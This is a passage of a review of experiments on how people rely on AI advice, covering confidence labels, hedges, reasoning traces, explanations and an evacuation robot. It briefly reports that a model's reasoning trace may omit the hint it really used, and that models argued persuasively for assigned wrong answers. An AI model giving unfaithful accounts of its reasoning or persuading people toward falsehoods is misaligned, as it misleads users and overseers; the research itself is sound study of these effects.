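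Kim and colleagues themselves chose which answers to hedge. They showed that people respond to expressed doubt, but this means a hedge on a correct answer can do harm by making people doubt it. Whether hedging helps in practice depends on which answers models hedge, and later studies have concentrated on that.

### Labels that point the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence labels are wrong. Their 184 participants attempted 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles, while participants in a pilot study, working alone, got about 26% right.

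For eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the answer, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. For seven, it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. The remaining five had the medium label. After people saw the advice, the share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it didn't, though the 2-point rise could be due to chance.

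When the confidence label was misleading, people solving these puzzles sometimes accepted wrong advice, but they were more likely to reject right advice. The researchers measured automation bias among people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, as the ratio of how often they gave up their answer to how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice carried low confidence and 0.46 when it carried high confidence. They measured conservatism bias among people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one, as the ratio of how often they rejected the right answer to how often they took it. That ratio was 0.54 when the right answer carried high confidence and 6.29 when it carried low confidence.

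Fregosi and colleagues call the ill-fitting labels miscalibrated, but here the word means something different from an overconfident adviser's steady exaggeration. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted eight times and misled seven times, so it carried almost no information and nobody could have learned to correct for it. The experiment is good evidence that people follow such labels strongly, but weaker evidence about how they respond to an AI that exaggerates every rating by a similar amount. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), whose work Fregosi and colleagues discuss as a partial exception, found that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes even improved people's decisions, because people don't take probabilities at face value.

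Each kind of label also came with its own puzzles, in the same order for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that these puzzles may explain some of the difference between 20 and 2 points.

Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The accuracy of the confidence label mattered much less, with averages of 2.21 for accurate labels and 2.09 for inaccurate ones. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch without being able to name it. There may be a simpler explanation, since some participants could presumably check a proposed solution once they had seen it, and noticed when a confident one was wrong. In either case, a developer who judged this assistant by its users' ratings would have had more reason to make it sound confident than to make its labels accurate.

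### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

If an AI consistently overstates its confidence, people may be able to learn how much to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, using a variation on their earlier dot-colour task. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation, saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They immediately found out whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

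The animation contained equal numbers of dots in every colour, so watching it closely didn't help, and the researchers set the AI to be "right" on half the trials. The only useful information was the AI's confidence rating. The researchers randomly gave each participant an AI with one of four confidence patterns. The table shows a typical rating for right and wrong answers under each pattern, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in the first ten trials and the last ten.

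| Pattern | Typical rating when right | Typical rating when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they still recognised 92% of its right answers. They had learned to distrust its answer when it gave a rating of 50%, and to start believing it somewhere between 70% and 80%. Fifty trials took most people about nine minutes, so the AI's overconfidence did little lasting harm.

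The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. At first participants did worse than chance, because they trusted high ratings that marked wrong answers. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if they judged 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials correctly. With the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% under each of the other patterns. Only about 50 people saw each pattern, so the true share of non-learners with the reversed AI could plausibly be between 30% and 58%. The cut-off is also rough, because someone who guessed on every trial would pass it about 13% of the time.

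### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which each person carries a private conversion rule from the AI's rating to the chance that it is right. If c is the AI's rating and v is the chance the person gives it, the rule is a straight line on the logit scale:

logit v = b + w × logit c

The intercept, b, is baseline trust, which determines what the person believes when the rating is 50% and logit c is zero. The slope, w, is how strongly the person's belief follows the rating. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 means the person takes ratings at face value, a slope of 0 means they ignore them, and a negative slope means their belief falls as the rating rises.

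After each trial, the person learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The prediction error is g − v, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. Both parts of the rule then move in proportion to it:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × logit c

The learning rates α and β set the size of the steps, and the rates can be different when the AI is right than when it is wrong. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe how animals learn that one event predicts another.

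We can use the experiment's estimates to follow one step. People started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. Suppose a person with these values is paired with the overconfident AI, which gives a rating of 90% and turns out to be wrong.

1. The logit of 90% is 2.20, so logit v = 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12. The person gives the AI an 89% chance of being right.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
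3. When this AI was wrong, the average learning rates were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for the slope. Trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
4. The slope falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
5. The next time the AI gives a rating of 90%, the person puts its chance of being right at 82%. A rating of 50%, which used to mean a 65% chance, now means 55%.

One confident mistake therefore lowers trust in the AI at every level of confidence, mainly by reducing baseline trust. By the last trial, average trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, while the slope relating trust to the AI's confidence ratings had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. People had become suspicious of the AI in general and also more attentive to differences between its ratings. Trust in the underconfident AI rose to 2.5. In both cases, people adjusted their trust most after the outcomes that best exposed the AI's bias,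 which were confident mistakes by the overconfident AI and correct advice with a low rating from the underconfident AI.

In the model, people who mastered the reversed pattern differed from those who didn't in how much they adjusted the slope after the AI was wrong. The learners' rate for the slope was 0.50 in those cases, and the non-learners' was 0.015. Both groups began with a positive slope, and their trust changed at similar speeds. After the same confident mistake as in the example, a learner's slope would drop from 0.69 to −0.29, so this person would already treat high confidence as a bad sign. A non-learner's slope would drop only to 0.66. By the end, the non-learners' average slope was about zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one.

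The model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. The model describes the learning well, but this does not prove that people mentally store two numbers and adjust them in this way.

The conditions were also unusually favorable for learning. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and by the formula given earlier, the AUC of these ratings is above 0.99, higher than that of most actual models. Participants also got feedback immediately after every trial. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none, which is what most people who ask a chatbot for advice get. However, participants could not check the AI's picks themselves, whereas people outside the laboratory sometimes can.

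### A robot that admitted its mistakes

In an emergency, people have to decide whether to rely on a machine with very little experience of it. In a University of California, Merced, study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, people followed a robot that had proved to be a poor guide. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* and Hong (2026), on the Korean news site Insight, describe the experiment.

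About 300 students wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a robot on a tour of a detailed copy of a real laboratory building. The robot took two wrong turns, and each time it said it had made a mistake. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater supplied warmth; in the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it. 59% did, walking past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

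Participants were more likely to follow a humanoid robot (69%) than one that didn't look human (49%). If the two groups were about the same size, as the overall figure implies, the true difference is probably between 9 and 31 percentage points. Participants who already liked robots were also more likely to follow. The researchers think that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to stay close to others, which is dangerous when the companion is a machine that makes errors.

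When the robot lost power and stopped giving directions, every participant fled or hid, so they evidently recognised the danger and knew how to respond, even though the fire was virtual and couldn't burn them. This doesn't settle why they followed the robot while it was working. Some may have taken its directions as part of the experimenters' instructions and assumed they were supposed to follow them.

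The 59% figure also can't show whether the admissions helped, because that would take comparisons with a robot that made the same wrong turns without admitting them and with one that made none. It does show that admitting two mistakes isn't enough to stop most people from following. The robot admitted to earlier wrong turns but expressed no doubt when it told people to follow it. Saying at the moment of the alarm that it wasn't sure of the way out would be much closer to the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

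Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that people also followed faulty robots in the team's earlier evacuation experiments. According to UC Merced's website, more than half of the participants in another of the Merced simulations delayed leaving because a robot had told them to stay.

### How well current models signal doubt

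A model can signal most plainly that it doesn't know something by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures what it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The rate differs widely between leading models. A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate is not proof of good judgement and should be read alongside the number of questions the model gets right. Still, an unhedged answer from one of these models may call for much more suspicion than the same answer from another, and readers can't tell from the wording which kind of model they are dealing with.

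When a model hedges, its words may not mean what people take them to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a dictionary of 115 expressions of uncertainty from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. For example, "toss-up" means a 50% probability. They had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer test questions using such expressions, and used the dictionary to convert the expressions into probabilities. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set.

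The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC fell below 0.5. A person would have done slightly better by trusting its hedged answers more than its confident ones. Li and Steyvers found that 44% of their participants failed to learn this reversed pattern. Duan and colleagues also found that models often use words like "possible" at considerably lower levels of uncertainty than people do.

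One proposed method learns a separate dictionary of confidence expressions for each model. It gives each expression the value that best fits the model's record of right and wrong answers, and pulls similar expressions towards similar values. The learned dictionary clearly beat other methods that examine a single answer, and did about as well as methods that ask the model the same question many times. People made the same correction in their heads with the overconfident AI, but here a computer does it and needs a record of marked answers to start from.

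Human readers don't agree on the meaning of hedges either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), GPT-5 mini phrased answers with varying certainty in seven languages, and native speakers marked the lowest and highest confidence each phrase could express. In English, the range averaged about 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident.

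With only seven to ten people per language, these differences could partly reflect who happened to take part. Speakers of the same language probably disagree more than the figures suggest, because the researchers excluded people whose readings of clearly certain or clearly doubtful phrases were far from the expected ones. This is a reasonable attention check, but it may also have removed attentive people who read the phrases unusually.

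Percentages are less vague than words, but they can be worse calibrated. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of models' confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities inside the model were the best calibrated, followed by how often the model repeated its answer when asked again, then verbal hedges, and last the percentages that models stated in their answers. Calibration was also better in English than in the other languages. In most advice experiments, the numbers came from a simulated adviser whose ratings the researchers had made informative, but a figure of 90% in a chatbot's reply isn't guaranteed to be informative.

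A model's hedges could be useful even if it used them differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question several more times and checked how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it, then measured how well the average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again.

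The table gives results for five of the models, with errors in percentage points. The spread shows how much internal confidence varied between hedges, as a share of the average confidence. The last column is a correlation, where 1 would mean that a model's hedges ranked in the same order in every set of questions.

| Model | Error, same set of questions | Error, different set | Spread between hedges | Agreement in ranking |
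|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 26 | 16% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 12 | 8% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 22 | 22% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 13 | 17% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 29 | 29% | 0.46 |

GPT-5's error more than doubled when the questions changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, partly because its confidence varied little from one hedge to another. If a model is about equally confident whichever hedge it uses, its confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn very little from its choice of hedge.

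The agreement in ranking is high partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models were fairly consistent in having more confidence in sentences without a hedge, but much less consistent in how their confidence differed between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly". Whether a sentence has a hedge is therefore a better guide for readers than the exact word.

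Internal confidence in this study means how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. But in most of the models, the same hedge went with higher internal confidence on sets of questions that the model answered more accurately. The meaning of a hedge therefore shifts with the difficulty of the subject, which limits how useful a learned dictionary or a reader's practice can be. Someone who has learned how often a chatbot's "probably" is right on trivia questions may have to start again with medical ones, where nobody tells them which answers are correct.

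## Advice experiments: showing the AI's reasoning

Someone who can't tell how much doubt a chatbot's "probably" expresses could instead look at how it reached its answer. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace might restate a maths problem, try a method and correct a mistake. Some chatbots display the whole trace, while those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

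Written steps give readers more to check than a bare answer does, and they show where the model rechecked or revised its work. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 places per reasoning trace where a model checked a recent step, and another six where it checked its final answer. A step that the model keeps revising is a good place to look for a mistake.

But a trace may not record how the model produced its answer. A model might choose an option because of a hint in the question, then write a derivation that doesn't mention the hint. Palod and colleagues cite research in which correct traces were only loosely associated with correct answers. A reader can still check whether the steps are valid, even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer.

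The reasoning steps could also persuade people without helping them judge the answer. According to the fluency account, people decide how well they understand something partly by how easily it reads. A smooth explanation can therefore produce the same feeling of understanding whether the answer is right or wrong. People may also take length as a sign of thorough work, or respond to the display itself. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot that discussed personal problems showed no thinking, thinking in a supportive tone, or thinking in an expert tone, and this changed how empathetic and trustworthy people found it.

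### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people a fictional language model's answers to difficult questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers, although they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did.

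People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned answers in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. These conversations persuaded people more often than a hint that only named the answer. But the models had little advantage when they argued for the truth, except with participants who were already very confident in their own answer.

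Participants could not tell from the arguments alone which model to believe. When they never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time.

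### Answer only, summary or full trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared three ways of presenting an AI's answer. In their experiment, 559 people in the United States worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and had to consult a chatbot on each one. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw the answer with a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The chatbot alone got five of the ten problems right.

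| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal of the chatbot, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The summary made people trust the chatbot more and find it more interesting and exciting, but it didn't help them solve more problems. People who saw the full trace solved fewer, yet they estimated their scores about as high as everyone else did, so they overestimated themselves the most. Even people who saw no reasoning overestimated their scores by nearly two problems, so traces can't be the main cause of the overestimation.

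It isn't clear that the length of the trace lowered the scores. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full trace is not available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the third group. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may have made different mistakes, or one model's explanations may have been clearer. The third group was also the only one that had to press a button. These differences don't affect the comparison between the summary and the bare answer.

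Participants' descriptions of what they did suggest another reason for the lower scores. About 35% of those with the full trace mostly took their answers from the AI, compared with 27% of those with the summary. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

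The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of showing reasoning came through trust in the chatbot and how much through its appeal. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust and appeal. People who found the chatbot more appealing overestimated their own scores more, even at the same level of trust, while trust made no clear difference among people who found it equally appealing. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people took a smooth, enjoyable interaction as evidence that they had performed well, which fits the fluency account.

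This path is small, though. The reported coefficients imply that greater appeal added about 0.14 problems to overestimation, roughly a fifth of the full trace's total effect. Trust and appeal were also closely correlated (r = 0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so some may have liked it more because they thought they had done well. A direct test would vary how smoothly the same reasoning reads.

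### When people know something the AI doesn't

In Chen, Gao and Liang's *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating of personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. They had set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the third rating and less accurate than people with it.

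One group saw no reasoning, one saw a brief version with one line of reasoning, and one saw a longer version with three. The table shows how often final decisions agreed with the AI and by how many percentage points accuracy rose once people had the third rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, person knows more | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
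| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement as increased trust, but agreement is a behaviour, and here it was over-reliance. The AI had never seen the personality rating, so its reasoning gave people no reason to ignore it. They still followed the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, and they benefited less from the information only they had. Agreeing more had been sensible for the first 20 candidates, because the AI's judgements were more accurate than theirs.

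The effect was modest, at four percentage points, or less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions, and every group benefited from using the third rating. Some of the difference in gains may also be because seeing the reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first half, leaving less room for improvement.

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement, and participants gave the summary and the full trace nearly equal ratings for trust and appeal. In the study led by Steyvers, longer explanations did make people more confident. The difference may be due to the tasks. A short argument may be enough to persuade someone who is weighing two or three ratings, while people may be more impressed by a long explanation when they can't answer the question themselves.

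### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues wanted to know which explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They showed high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers, and the others also saw its trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

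| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. In their data, it was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers.

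People rejected more wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than with any other format. Palod and colleagues write that only this format also helped people accept more right answers, but the summary did both too, to a lesser degree. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Showing arguments on both sides is worth testing in a larger study, especially since a related method, debate between AIs, is meant to help people who rate AI output.

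In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the actual trace. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so people's feeling that they understand an AI is a poor guide to whether they do.

People sometimes took a trace they found unhelpful as a warning. They accepted only 36% of the answers that came with such traces, and 67% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct.

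### Finding mistakes in the steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted mistakes in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of someone's behaviour, with an AI's explanation and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves, or included a detail that was not in the picture or description.

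When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed an omission. When the explanation was sound, 16% still reported an error. Contradictions and invented details are visible in the text, but to spot an omission, readers have to know what should be there. Some may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were the most common fault in explanations that six models wrote without planted errors, so people may often encounter the type of error they are least likely to notice.

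People also reported errors less often when the explanations were worded more confidently, in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. Tone barely changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the AI. The percentages appear to include sound explanations, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

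People who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation, with averages of 3.1 and 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Those who reported the error averaged 2.0. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already agreed with the verdict may also have read less carefully and so missed the error.

People find mistakes more easily when they can check each step on the page. In Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. They found the exact faulty step 66% of the time in plain text and 85% of the time in an interactive diagram. They judged whether a solution was correct with 73.5% accuracy using the text and 85.6% using the diagram. However, nine in ten solutions contained an error, so calling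 every solution wrong would have been 90% accurate, better than the students did with either format.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for showing an LLM's reasoning, with 50 participants. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the error-free traces. Slightly more people preferred a format that began with a plan, but participants using it located only 57% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 19%. Both false alarm rates are very uncertain because they probably represent two and five mistakes, each out of about 26 judgements.

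Plain text ranked last in Zhou and colleagues' study and first in Lim and colleagues', but the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues presented the same steps in a clearer layout, while Lim and colleagues had the model write different steps for each format. A clear layout may help people find errors even if an added plan distracts them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave participants different tasks. Zhou, Lim and Park and their colleagues asked participants to look for errors in the reasoning, which people using a chatbot may not do unprompted. Fernandes and colleagues' participants were solving problems, and many took answers from the reasoning trace.

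The studies also differed in what people could check. A school maths solution contains nearly everything a reader needs to test it. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants lacked the knowledge to test the steps they were reading. In the hiring experiment, even checking the AI's reasoning perfectly would not have revealed the missing personality rating, so people had to remember that the AI didn't have it. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources may have helped because they gave people evidence from outside the model's account.

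These comparisons are less certain because the models differed. Fernandes and colleagues propose keeping the task the same and varying whether people can easily check the answer, for example with a calculator or a search. They also suggest using one model to produce both the full traces and the summaries, which would show whether longer reasoning itself makes people do worse.

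## Advice experiments: what AI help does to people's judgement of their own knowledge

In the experiment on reasoning traces, even people who saw only the chatbot's answers overestimated their scores. So getting an answer from an AI may change how much people think they know, even when they see no reasoning. Experiments can measure this by letting people say "I don't know" and counting how often they do so with and without an AI. Other experiments compare people's confidence, or their estimates of their own scores, with how well they did.

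### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

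Some participants, chosen at random, could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always answered these questions wrongly. In Study 1a, the model replied live but sometimes failed to respond. From Study 1b onwards, the researchers showed prerecorded replies. Participants chose whether to see the advice, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying they didn't know. The percentages below are shares of all six questions.

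| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

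The advice replaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Among the unpaid participants in Study 4, wrong answers rose from 38% without AI to 92% with it. About 33 points of that increase came from questions people would otherwise have left unanswered, and 20 from questions they would have got right. Someone who copied every recorded reply would have scored roughly 6% to 11%, because a few replies happened to match answers the researchers accepted. Unpaid participants with AI scored about the same.

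The researchers measured confidence only in Study 2, where it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants. The average of 30 includes questions that people didn't answer. But even if they had rated their confidence at zero on all of those, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, paid participants also said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect of payment, but found no sign of that.

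Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a participant is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in Study 4, the average participant would have lost about 39 cents on the six questions with AI and 4 cents without it. Larger sums might make people more cautious.

### Why the researchers used wrong advice

People who consult an AI that is usually right may stop saying "I don't know" simply because they have learned the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted a case where people learned almost nothing from the advice, so that better information could not explain the change. They picked visual details because people rarely write about them online, and language models learn largely from online text.

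This choice also means the results can't show how much harm AI advice does in general. The researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to name the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the other questions right. With one of these models, participants would probably have given more correct answers than people without AI. The researchers didn't test whether advice from these models would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

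Whether a decision is sensible depends on what a person could know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people who had seen no results expected an AI to do much better at trivia than other people would. Participants with similar expectations had good reason to believe the advice about films.

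This leaves two explanations for the results. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Or the threshold may have stayed the same, and people answered because they believed the AI. Someone who is 76% sure of an answer has no reason to say "I don't know". An experiment could distinguish the two by asking people how confident they are in a possible answer before they decide whether to give it. If the threshold had fallen, people with AI would answer more often than equally confident people without it.

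### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested advice that was right about half the time. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

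Participants with AI access could use or ignore a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. The researchers ran three main experiments and a small online check, with 1,372 people in all.

The table shows how often people answered correctly in the first and third experiments. The columns for right and wrong AI include questions where people had access to the chatbot but didn't open it.

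| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, some of whom could use a chatbot. Those with access used it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident in their answers overall than people without AI (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not clearly fall when they received more wrong advice.

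Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because people often give the same wrong answers unaided, and the researchers didn't collect answers before people consulted the chatbot. The drop in accuracy, from 46% to 32%, is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. If people who didn't open the chatbot did as well as they would have without one, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where people used it.

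The experiments also didn't observe how carefully people examined the advice. Someone who checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counted as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Across the studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and gave the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7% of the time.

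In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy with and without AI. Under this limit, accuracy differed greatly between questions where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

Half the participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the effect of each is unknown. Their accuracy was about 15 points higher than the other group's when the AI was wrong, but 22 points higher without AI, so they may have been thinking harder in general without becoming especially suspicious of the chatbot.

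People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system that can supplement or replace the other two. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments show that a chatbot can strongly influence answers to short puzzles, but they don't test whether a third system explains this better than the older idea that people take advice from sources they trust.

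### Whether deferring to an AI is a failure

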